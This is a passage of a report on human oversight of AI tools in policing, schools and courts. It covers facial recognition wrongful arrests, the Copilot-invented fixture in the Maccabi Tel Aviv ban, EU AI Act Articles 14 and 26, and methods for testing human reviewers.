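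The city denies breaking the law and says its investigators did not rely on facial recognition alone. In its answer to the lawsuit, it acknowledged that Fargo police had no written policy on the technology and no in-house training, according to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*. The department has since stopped using West Fargo's results, and its interim chief told A&E Crime + Investigation that it has adopted a formal policy.

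In both cases, a match was treated as more certain after one police force passed it to another. The force that made the arrest had not run the search, and may have assumed that a colleague elsewhere had checked the match.

### How many wrongful arrests there have been

Nobody has a complete count of wrongful arrests involving facial recognition. The ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* lists American cases by name. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project knew of at least 16 by September 2026, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. The known cases are few compared with the number of searches, but they include only people who found out that facial recognition had led police to them. An ACLU lawyer says that some officers deliberately avoid recording its use.

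The way police use facial recognition matches suggests that there are more wrongful arrests than the known cases. In January 2025 the Washington Post reported on detailed records it had obtained from 23 American police departments. Fifteen of the departments had arrested people with no evidence connecting them to the crime other than a match and somebody's opinion that the faces looked alike. Some of those people were presumably guilty, so the records don't show how many of the arrests were wrongful.

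In Britain, South Wales Police has paid damages to a black man whom it held for 13 hours. Software had ranked him 32nd on a list of possible facial matches for a stalking suspect. Somebody must have had a reason, evidently a bad one, for choosing him despite the 31 likelier matches.

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary found in a November 2026 report that British investigators did not always corroborate facial recognition matches before acting on them. A match does not meet the legal standard for evidence of identification, but about a third of officers in an accompanying survey were wrong or unsure about this. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. Only 13% of the database's eligible users took part, and the others may have known more or less.

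The inspectorate could not tell whether the algorithm's bias had caused any wrongful arrests, though better records might have shown this. Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their searches, but LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that only two forces in England and Wales had audited the correct number. Seven had not appointed an auditor, and two auditors could not get into the database.

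### Limits on arresting from a match

Detroit has tightened its rules on facial recognition more than once. In 2019 the city limited searches to still photographs and to investigations of violent crimes and home invasions. These limits did not protect Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police arrested for carjacking in February 2023, when she was eight months pregnant. A search had produced her photograph, and the victim then picked her out of a photo line-up.

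A line-up that follows a facial recognition match largely repeats the search, so it provides little independent evidence. The software finds somebody who resembles the culprit, the police show her picture to a witness, and the witness agrees that she resembles the culprit. In 2024 Detroit settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its officers had wrongly arrested in 2020. The settlement requires police to have independent evidence before they arrest anyone on the basis of a match or a line-up that directly follows one. The department also agreed to train officers and to audit the cases since 2017 in which it had used facial recognition to obtain a warrant.

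None of the six wrongful arrests that the ACLU of Georgia lists after Woodruff's was in Detroit. This is encouraging, but the list also has no Detroit case from the 16 months before the settlement, and a list of known cases will miss some. The allegation about West Fargo is also encouraging. West Fargo's policy prohibited officers from relying exclusively on a match, and its investigators reportedly dropped the lead that Fargo police, who had no policy, took to a judge.

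Laws in Maryland and Washington State bar police from using a match as the only basis for probable cause, the standard for an arrest. The strength of these laws depends on what counts as a second piece of evidence. Thames Valley Police could say it had complied with such a rule because its officers looked at the pictures and formed their own opinion. Detroit's requirement is stronger because the extra evidence has to connect the person to the crime by another route.

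### The police case for the technology

Police have used live facial recognition to arrest many people they were looking for. London's force made 962 arrests with it between September 2024 and September 2025, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*, and now claims more than 3,000 in two years. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) credits fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, with 173 arrests in about six months, including suspects wanted for rape and kidnap. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, officers used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaching their conditions.

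Results elsewhere have been more modest. Thames Valley Police's scans of about 100,000 faces had led to six arrests when Wilding and Booth wrote. Wilding's analysis suggests that police identify suspects this way most often for theft.

Retrospective facial recognition searches mainly save time. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales study in which identifying somebody took about 14 days without the software and typically minutes with it. In one case, police arrested a man within 48 hours of his attack on a woman he had followed off a bus. He later received a life sentence. Faster identification can protect the next victim and clear an innocent suspect sooner. *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, from the inspectorate HMICFRS, adds that police now have less need to publish pictures of unidentified people in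 the media.

The overall effect of all this is harder to show. Reported crime in Croydon fell by 10.5% on the previous year while the cameras were there, but crime can fall for many reasons. Wilding found in earlier figures that crime had risen in one of the areas next to the cameras and in three of six neighbouring wards. A senior officer told the High Court that an arrest by traditional methods cost 53.9% more than one with facial recognition, but that figure counted officers' hours and left out the cost of the technology. Police make more than 300,000 retrospective searches a year, yet the inspectorate found that forces generally could not show that these searches had clearly improved performance.

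The arrests are still a real benefit, and better checking would prevent few of them. When the software identifies a burglary suspect in minutes, police can usually still arrest him after an officer spends an afternoon checking where he was on the day. They may have to act sooner if he is dangerous or about to flee, but there was no sign of that with Choudhury, and the Fargo thefts were already weeks old.

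### The law in Britain

In 2020 the civil liberties campaigner Ed Bridges won a case against South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition. The Court of Appeal held that the force had breached privacy, data protection and equality law. The force's rules left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. It also had not taken reasonable steps to check whether the software was biased by race or sex.

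The force had pointed out that an officer reviewed each possible match before anyone acted on it. The judges did not accept that this answered the equality claim, partly because people also make mistakes, especially when identifying faces. Police forces made much the same argument in the later dispute over the database's threshold.

After the judgment, forces paused live facial recognition for nearly two years and then expanded it. British police scanned 8.6 million faces in 2025, up from 4.7 million the year before. They still operate under data protection and human rights law, the common law and guidance, without a dedicated statute. Britain also has no rule like the one in the EU's AI Act that generally requires two people to confirm a match.

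The government announced on 4 November 2026 that it would legislate to require police use of live facial recognition to be proportionate and based on intelligence that wanted people may be in the area. Besides helping to protect privacy, that condition would reduce the share of alerts that are false, which is higher when few of the people scanned are wanted. All police technologies of this kind would need independent testing for bias. A new watchdog could seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules, and a statutory code of practice would set the details. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the framework will also cover other biometric technologies and other public bodies.

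As of mid-November, ministers had not yet put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament. William Webster, the biometrics commissioner, welcomed the plan but asked which safeguards would be in the law itself and whether the watchdog would have enough money and expertise, according to Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail*. The government expects forces to start using a more accurate search algorithm in 2027. This should reduce false matches, but it still can't find a culprit who isn't in the database, and officers who have heard that the new software is unbiased may check its results less.

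### The football match that never took place

Commanders also use AI to prepare advice, and errors in that advice can affect thousands of people. In October 2025 West Midlands Police assessed the risk of a match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. Its report went to the local safety advisory group, which brings together the council, police and other bodies. The report mentioned an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham that Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, had invented.

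The Home Secretary told the Commons that police recommended excluding the visiting supporters, the advisory group advised it and Birmingham City Council made the decision (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Anyone involved could have checked the claim by looking up the fixture in a minute or two. But a member of the advisory group would reasonably expect police intelligence to have been checked already, and nothing in the report showed that the claim came from a chatbot.

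The chief constable, Craig Guildford, and a colleague then wrongly told Parliament that a faulty Google search was to blame. Guildford had to correct this in a letter to the Home Affairs Committee, as Sky Sports' *Police chief apologises for erroneous Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban evidence* reports. He had also told inspectors that the force had not used AI for the report. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* reports that another interviewee told them the claim came from Copilot. A commander can't review how his staff use a tool if he doesn't know they are using it.

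The invented match probably did not cause the ban. Police Professional's *'Confirmation bias' influenced WMP's recommendation to ban Maccabi Tel Aviv fans* reports the preliminary assessment that Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, gave the Home Secretary in January 2026. Cooke found that the decision to allow no away tickets rested on oral briefings on 7 and 16 October, and that the force had tended to look for evidence to support the view it already held. That tendency may explain why the false claim survived. An officer who already thinks the supporters are dangerous has little reason to question another example of trouble, whether it comes from a colleague or a chatbot.

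### The school alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil, was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had just finished a packet of crisps. Omnilert's gun-detection software, which searches the school's camera footage, flagged the packet as a possible weapon. Armed police arrived, made him kneel and handcuffed him before they found out what he had been holding.

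According to the principal's letter to families, staff in the school system's safety department quickly checked the picture, saw no weapon and correctly cancelled the alert. But the alert had also gone to the school's administrators. The principal, who did not realise it had been cancelled, reported it to the officer assigned to the school, who called the local police for support.

The reviewer had enough time, information and skill, but her decision did not determine whether the police responded. The school could have changed this by sending alerts only to the safety department and passing on to police only those a reviewer had confirmed. If the gun were real, this would delay the call to police by the length of the review. If a few seconds is too long, the school could alert the police at once, provided that every officer who received the alert also receives any cancellation before reaching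 the pupil.

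## What the law requires of human oversight

Someone did check the gun alert about Taki Allen, so a law requiring only that a person check every alert would not have protected him. Requiring that the checker be able to stop the police response might have, because the school would then have needed a way to put her cancellation into effect. A stricter law could require the school to show that the check works in practice, for example with the results of drills using false alerts.

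The three duties differ in how hard it is to prove compliance. A signature shows that a person was involved. Showing that the person could intervene requires inspecting the system and the procedure around it. Showing that the interventions work requires data on what reviewers do when the machine is wrong, which few organisations collect.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The main oversight duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider's duties are in Article 14, which the European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces as amended up to 27 July 2026.

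Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them in use. Under paragraph 2, the oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. A judge who signs machine-written drafts without reading them is arguably misusing the software in a foreseeable way. Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or both.

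Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- (a) understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with malfunctions;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias;
- (c) interpret its output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene, or stop it so that it halts in a safe state.

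Clause (a) is demanding. Few participants in the heart-sound experiment reported the AI's decline without prompting, so a provider that takes the clause seriously will probably have to supply an alarm or regular feedback on accuracy, as well as a manual.

Clauses (d) and (e) give the overseer powers but do not require her to approve each output, so a human on the loop can satisfy them. The reference to a safe state matters because stopping can be dangerous. A drug pump, for example, may need to fall back to a fixed dose rather than switch off.

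A person needs information, competence, authority and time to change an outcome. Article 14 covers the first three fairly well but does not mention time. An overseer could have every ability the article lists and still have only 20 seconds for each case.

### Two people to confirm a face

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which includes live facial recognition and searches of stored images. The deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This is the only part of Article 14 that requires human approval before an output takes effect.

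The rule has a broad exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A country can therefore exempt its police, who are among the most likely users.

A second check would help, but most alerts would still be wrong. In the earlier example of a camera scanning a crowd with two wanted people in it, only about 25% of alerts were right after one operator had rejected half of the false ones. A second operator with the same skill would raise that to about 39% if the two operators' mistakes were independent. They probably would not be, because a close lookalike can fool both operators.

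### What deployers must do

Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, they must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The "support" requirement is the best basis for arguing that deployers must give reviewers enough time, but no court has yet had to decide whether it includes that duty.

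Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and at least six months. Six months would be too short for a court that wanted to compare a risk score with a defendant's conduct over the next two years.

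Under Article 26, police searching stored images for a particular suspect or convicted person need authorisation, either beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. They do not need it for the initial identification of a potential suspect from objective facts directly linked to the crime. The search that produced Alvi Choudhury's photograph would probably have fallen under this exception, since the police were trying to identify a burglar on security footage.

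Police may not base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the output of such a search. An officer could satisfy this rule just by looking at the pictures, unless courts refuse to count that as further evidence. The American laws against arresting on a match alone have the same weakness.

Police must record each search in the case file and report annually on their use of the technology. These records would help an investigator reconstruct a mistaken arrest, but the article does not require police to count the false matches that officers caught.

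### Courts and police

The AI Act covers courts and police through the list of high-risk uses in its Annex III. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page classes software as high-risk if it drafts judgments or selects precedents by analysing the facts of a case. It excludes software that only transcribes hearings, though that could change if the software also picks out the key arguments for the judge.

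Some systems on the list are exempt from the high-risk rules because they do only narrow, preparatory or corrective work. One example is software that compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and points out facts she has not addressed. This exemption is sensible because the judge has formed her own view before she sees the software's output.

Risk scores do not qualify for this exemption, because they profile individuals. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page classes the tools that criminal courts, police and probation officers use to estimate reoffending as high-risk. According to the page, the police categories do not cover software that detects weapons or gunshots, or software that predicts where crime will happen without assessing particular people. A European school using the same gun-detection software as Baltimore County might therefore have no duties under Articles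 14 and 26, even though a false alert can bring armed police to a child.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), which give these examples, state that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission plans separate guidelines on how to meet the high-risk requirements.

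Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier object that no authority reviews this decision before the product goes on sale. A provider may claim that its software merely supports a human assessment, but a reviewer with automation bias may rely on its output so heavily that it determines the outcome. They suggest requiring providers to consider this risk before claiming the exemption.

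### Medical devices and aircraft

Under European Union law, AI in a medical device is high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale and the AI is either a safety component or the device itself. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software meant only to assist the user or improve performance no longer counts as having a safety function. But a component still qualifies if its failure would endanger people, so a maker could not easily exclude surgical navigation software from the definition by saying it only assists the surgeon.

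The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit certain duties, including those in Article 14 but not those in Article 26, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Hospitals will therefore keep their duties as deployers, but the rules on how a device must let a surgeon oversee it may come mainly from device law. This would avoid duplicate paperwork, but patients would lose protection if the Commission treated a general duty to make a device safe as equivalent to a specific duty to let the surgeon override it.

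Article 14 applies to airliners only indirectly. When the Commission writes aviation rules for AI safety components, it must take account of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14. The Omnibus extended this duty to more parts of aviation law. The duty is weaker than a requirement to apply Article 14, but it lets the rules allow for cases such as a collision warning, where a general power to override could kill people. It does not cover Article 26, so an airline's responsibility for its crews still comes from aviation law.

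### When the duties apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including those in courts and police forces, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. According to the Omnibus, this rule covers the whole type and model, so a manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit before the date can go on selling identical ones afterwards. In 2030, a private hospital could therefore buy a new surgical robot that does not have to meet Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities, including courts and police, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not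 changed.

The Omnibus also relaxed a general duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Deployers of high-risk systems will still have to choose competent overseers once Article 26 applies.

### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Until then, the broadest European duty comes from data protection law. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when the law authorises them with safeguards, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

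A separate directive covers personal data that police and criminal courts use to deal with crime. Its Article 11 requires EU countries to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless the law authorises such decisions and provides safeguards. The safeguards must include at least a right to human intervention.

Both rules raise the problem of a person who formally decides but always follows the machine. The Court of Justice addressed it in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. The German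 court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time.

The judgment makes it harder to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a nominal reviewer. Whether Article 22 applies depends on how heavily the final decision relies on the score, even if the person making it has real power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

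If a court applied this reasoning to bail, the result would depend on what judges do with the algorithm's score. In the mid-Atlantic city where researchers compared judges with an algorithm, judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain, so a European court would struggle to find that the score had decided those cases. But frequent agreement does not prove that a reviewer isn't thinking, because a perfect reviewer would agree 99% of the time with a machine that is right 99% of the time. A court would need to know what the reviewer did in the 1% of cases the machine got wrong.

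### Meaningful involvement in Britain

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in Britain's version of the GDPR. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The Act allows more automated decisions than the EU does, provided that people can find out about them, respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. It sets tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. It also makes similar changes to the rules for police.

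The Act does not list what makes involvement meaningful, though ministers can add detail by regulation. The fullest account is in AI guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, which first wrote it under the old law. Under this guidance, a reviewer's role must be active rather than token. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation, and weigh it against all the available data and any other relevant factors.

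This moves the test from being involved towards being able to intervene, and makes it depend more on the reviewer than on the result. A loan officer who reads every file, has full authority and refuses nearly everyone with a poor score would probably pass the British test, though under SCHUFA the score might still count as the decision. The British approach is fairer to a conscientious reviewer with a very good machine, but it is easier to satisfy with a job description that gives the reviewer authority only on paper.

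### The United States

The United States has no general law like Article 14 of the EU AI Act. Regulators set duties for their own sectors, as the FDA does for medical devices and the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft and crews.

The main rules for the federal government's own use of AI are in a memorandum that the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. Agencies must test "high-impact" AI before using it, monitor it, train the people who operate it, and provide for human oversight and for appeals. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements in particular cases. The memorandum does not bind the county judges who set bail or the city police who made most of the known wrongful arrests.

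State laws fill some of the gap, but unevenly. A 2025 Virginia law requires the responsible official to make decisions about matters such as pretrial release, sentencing and parole. Defendants can challenge an AI tool's recommendation in the ways the law already allows. However, an official who adopted every recommendation would still comply with the requirement.

California's privacy regulator has gone further for businesses that make significant decisions about people, in areas such as lending, jobs and healthcare. Under its rules, human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. These conditions closely resemble the British guidance, but they do not cover courts or police. Maryland and Washington State come closer to requiring a result, because they require evidence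 besides a facial recognition match for an arrest.

### Can anyone enforce awareness?

Clause (b) of Article 14 names automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that names a cognitive bias. There is little in the legislative history to explain why lawmakers chose this bias over others, such as algorithm aversion. They may have thought it better for people to wrongly reject a machine's advice than to wrongly follow it. Providers might then add warnings that make reviewers too sceptical, which would harm people whose cases the machine had decided correctly.

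A regulator can't directly observe whether reviewers are aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider should not be able to comply simply by putting a notice in the manual, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. If reviewers still show automation bias, that could be evidence that the provider failed to make them aware of it.

It is hard to prove that bias affected a particular decision. A reviewer who accepts one wrong output may have been biased, or may have weighed the evidence carefully and made a mistake. Showing bias usually requires examining many decisions, and repeating them as an experiment after a lawsuit begins would be slow and expensive. It also requires knowing what the right decisions were, and a court judgment can be checked only against another court's ruling.

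Laux and Ruschemeier think expert testimony is the most practical evidence for now. An expert could examine the warnings that reviewers received, or the time stamps on their decisions. If an official approved 300 recommendations in an hour, that would be enough to doubt that she had read them, even without an experiment. Time stamps are less useful for detecting a reviewer who spends five minutes on each case looking for reasons to agree.

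The duty also falls on too few organisations. Clause (b) binds the provider, which controls the screen and the instructions, but the deployer controls workload, staffing and training, which also affect automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26 should be read together with Article 14, so that deployers share the duty. This reading is plausible, but it is not explicit in the text.

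Requiring people to be aware of automation bias might achieve little, even if regulators enforced it perfectly. In Skitka's simulated flights, teaching students about the bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A duty to reduce the errors would be more useful, and a regulator could measure whether a deployer was meeting it.

### What standards could add

Technical standards are meant to turn the AI Act's general wording into instructions engineers can follow. A provider that complies with an official "harmonised" standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act, including on human oversight.

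The harmonised standards are late. Laux and Ruschemeier wrote in July 2025 that none had appeared, and a year later the Omnibus still gave their delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. It calls on the Commission to have the necessary support ready in time for the new dates. The standards bodies must also produce material for companies that must follow both the AI Act and product law, such as makers of medical devices.

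Laux and Ruschemeier want the standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including algorithm aversion as well as automation bias. Providers would then have to keep up with new findings instead of relying on what was known when the standards were written. The drawback is uncertainty. Studies of cognitive forcing, for instance, have had conflicting results, and a company could choose the study that suits its product. Industry may also have too much influence on the committees that write the standards.

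A standard could require a checklist of known causes of bias or a test of the actual reviewers. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the same range, from simple checklists to resource-intensive experiments. A checklist is cheap and would catch obvious faults, such as a stop button that nobody can reach. Only a test would show whether reviewers notice wrong outputs. Requiring a test for every high-risk system would be expensive, but the requirement seems reasonable for systems that can put someone in jail or injure a patient.

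### The four settings compared

The table shows the legal position in the EU once the high-risk rules apply. The AI Act sets no minimum share of wrong outputs that an overseer must catch. For most uses in Annex III, including court software, the provider assesses its own compliance.

| Setting | Who must decide | What they must be able to do | What proof the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating room | The AI Act does not require a surgeon to approve each action, but the hospital must assign a competent overseer | Interpret, override and safely stop the system, unless the Commission relies on equivalent device rules | An assessment of the device before sale; logs from its use |
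| Cockpit | The crew, except where aviation rules give a system priority, as with collision warnings | Whatever aviation rules require; new rules on AI must take account of Article 14 | Approval of the aircraft and training of the crew under aviation law |
| Courtroom | A judge; the AI Act's preamble states that final decisions must remain human | Understand the output, and disregard or override it | The provider's own assessment and technical documents; logs from use |
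| Police command centre | An officer; two people must confirm a biometric match unless the law exempts police | Reject a match, and base any adverse decision on more than the search result | An entry in the case file for each search of stored images; annual reports; logs |

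## How to test and organise human review

To find out how many of a machine's errors human reviewers catch, an organisation has to decide what the review should achieve, show reviewers some outputs it knows are wrong, and count how many they correct. It also has to give them few enough cases that they can check each one properly.

### Choosing a standard

A demanding standard requires person and machine together to do better than the machine alone. This suits a task the machine could safely and lawfully do by itself, because a reviewer who is there for accuracy but doesn't improve it only adds expense. A weaker standard, that the pair must not do worse than the person alone, suits a task that a person has to do anyway. For example, a court that leaves sentencing to a judge mainly needs to know whether a risk score makes her decisions worse.

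The same result can meet the weaker standard and fail the demanding one. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that in the trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 92%. These results might satisfy a hospital that offered the model as an optional aid, since there was no sign that it harmed the doctors' reasoning. But a hospital that wanted doctors to correct the model's diagnoses should be alarmed, because doctors using the model scored 16 points lower than the model alone.

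Because no test can prove that a pair never does worse, researchers choose a margin, such as two percentage points, and test enough cases to rule out a bigger loss. The organisation should set the standard and the margin before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to pick whichever standard the reviewers met.

### Planted errors at airports

Airports have long tested their X-ray screeners with planted threats. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. If the screener suspects a threat, she presses a button and learns at once whether the software had added it. If it had, she checks the bag again without the added image; otherwise, a colleague searches the bag. At many European airports, a screener who catches too few planted threats must retrain and pass a test before screening again.

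Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million planted threat images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. The screeners' scores on these images predicted how well they detected real prohibited items that testers tried to smuggle past them. This is good evidence that planted errors can measure more than skill at spotting planted errors.

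The planted threats have to look real, though. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners to rate 600 images of planted threats, and the ratings implied that about a third looked unrealistic. Some showed a gun lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. Screeners at the airport studied caught 88% of planted threats, but they would probably catch fewer real ones.

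People miss rare targets more often than common ones, so planting threats also keeps screeners alert. If an organisation plants errors for a month and then stops, its reviewers' performance may drop.

The screeners in the study by Buser and colleagues had no automatic explosive detection, so their scores don't measure automation bias. To test someone who reviews AI output, the organisation has to plant a wrong output. A hospital could add an old mammogram with a known cancer to a radiologist's list, give it a falsely low risk score, and intercept her answer before it reached a medical record. Real machine errors are best, because invented ones may be too obvious, like the gun on the purse.

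The hospital should also include outputs known to be correct and count how many the radiologist wrongly changes. The airport system recorded only hits and misses, so a screener could have raised her score by flagging more bags. Some airports reward or penalise screeners based on such scores, which gives screeners a reason to flag more.

### How many errors to plant

Suppose a reviewer catches 45 of 60 planted errors. Her score is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 84%, so she may miss anywhere from one error in six to more than one in three. If she catches 39 of the next 60, her score falls to 65%, but that drop could easily be due to chance.

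To show with 95% confidence that her miss rate is below 1%, a reviewer must catch about 300 planted errors without missing any. If she really missed 1% of errors, her chance of catching *n* in a row would be 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299. If she misses one, the test needs about 470 planted errors in total. Even a reviewer who misses only one error in 200 has about a 22% chance of catching 300 in a row, so many good reviewers would fail the 300-error test.

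Ranking reviewers is easier than proving that they are nearly perfect, but it still takes many tests. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted threats per airport screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners and the rest from luck. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if the score can affect somebody's job. By the formula they used, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 planted threats, and reaching 0.9 about 390. At the airport they studied, threats were planted in 2.9% of bags, so a screener would have to inspect about 3,400 bags to see 100 planted threats.

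A judge who sees a few hundred risk scores a year could not reach such numbers, so a court would have to combine several judges' results. It should still check how much the results vary between judges, because a good average can hide one judge who approves everything.

Testers also need to spread the errors over the working day, because a test held only at the start of a shift can miss a later drop in detection. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes a study of airport screeners in which detection began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, and fell faster as the shift went on.

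### What an override rate leaves out

Many organisations already know how often their reviewers override the machine, but this rate does not measure how carefully they check. Suppose a machine gets 950 of 1,000 cases right and two reviewers each override 50 outputs, a rate of 5%. If one overrides exactly the 50 wrong outputs, she raises accuracy from 95% to 100%. If the other picks 50 at random, she changes about 47 or 48 right outputs to wrong ones and corrects two or three, which lowers accuracy to about 90.5%. Angelova and colleagues found that stronger and weaker bail judges also overrode the algorithm about equally often.

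To interpret the rate, an organisation needs a record of each output, the version of the software that produced it, what else the reviewer could see, how long she took, what she decided and why. It also needs to find out what happened later. If reviewers record their own answer before seeing the machine's, the organisation can tell whether they agreed with it independently or changed their minds.

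The outputs that reviewers accept matter as much as those they override, but people rarely investigate cases where the reviewer and the machine agreed. A hospital could send a random sample of accepted outputs to a specialist who hasn't seen the machine's answer. Otherwise, it will learn about its reviewers' unnecessary overrides but little about the errors they let through.

### Alerts, minutes and staff

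Even a skilled reviewer can't check more cases than she has time for. Suppose software in a police command centre raises 120 alerts an hour, a proper check takes two minutes, and each operator can spend 45 minutes of every hour checking. Checking them all takes 240 minutes of work an hour, which is 5.3 operators' worth, so the centre needs six.

The table shows what happens with fewer, assuming that operators catch half of the wrong alerts they check properly and none of those they approve without a check.

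| Operators | Time available per alert | Alerts they can check properly | Wrong alerts they catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 min 15 s | All | 50% |
| 4 | 1 min 30 s | 75% | 38% |
| 2 | 45 s | 38% | 19% |
| 1 | 23 s | 19% | 9% |

A proper check takes two minutes. When operators have less time than that per alert, they approve some alerts without properly checking them. With two operators, this happens to most alerts. Averages can also hide the problem. If 240 alerts arrive in one busy hour, even six operators can check only 135 of them.

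Time pressure of this kind is easy to create by accident. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), specialists in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

An organisation that can't hire more reviewers can raise the threshold for alerts, let a queue build up, or choose which cases people see. In each case, it should record unchecked outputs as unchecked, so that nobody later mistakes them for cases a person has confirmed.

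### Which cases a person should see

A person can review every case, only the cases the machine marks as uncertain, or only those where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose a machine decides 10,000 cases and gets 500 wrong. The 2,000 cases it marks as uncertain contain 300 of the errors. Another 1,000 cases have high stakes and contain 50 errors. As in the worked example for the override formula, the reviewer corrects half of the errors she sees and wrongly changes one in twenty of the correct outputs.

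| Cases reviewed | Errors corrected | Right outputs spoiled | Errors that nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 250 | 475 | 0 |
| 2,000 uncertain | 150 | 85 | 200 |
| 1,000 high-stakes | 25 | About 48 | 450 |

Reviewing everything corrects the most errors but makes the results worse overall. Reviewing only the uncertain cases takes a fifth of the work and leaves 65 fewer errors than the machine alone. Reviewing the high-stakes cases adds a net total of about 23 errors, which is worthwhile only if the errors the reviewer corrects are on average almost twice as harmful as those she introduces.

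Sending people the uncertain cases works only if the machine's confidence scores are a good guide to when it is likely to be wrong. In this example, nobody reviews the 200 errors it made with high confidence. Checking a random sample of the confident cases would show whether that number was growing. Sending reviewers only uncertain cases also changes their job. A radiologist who sees only difficult scans gets no break from them and may forget what a normal scan looks like.

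### The MASAI trial

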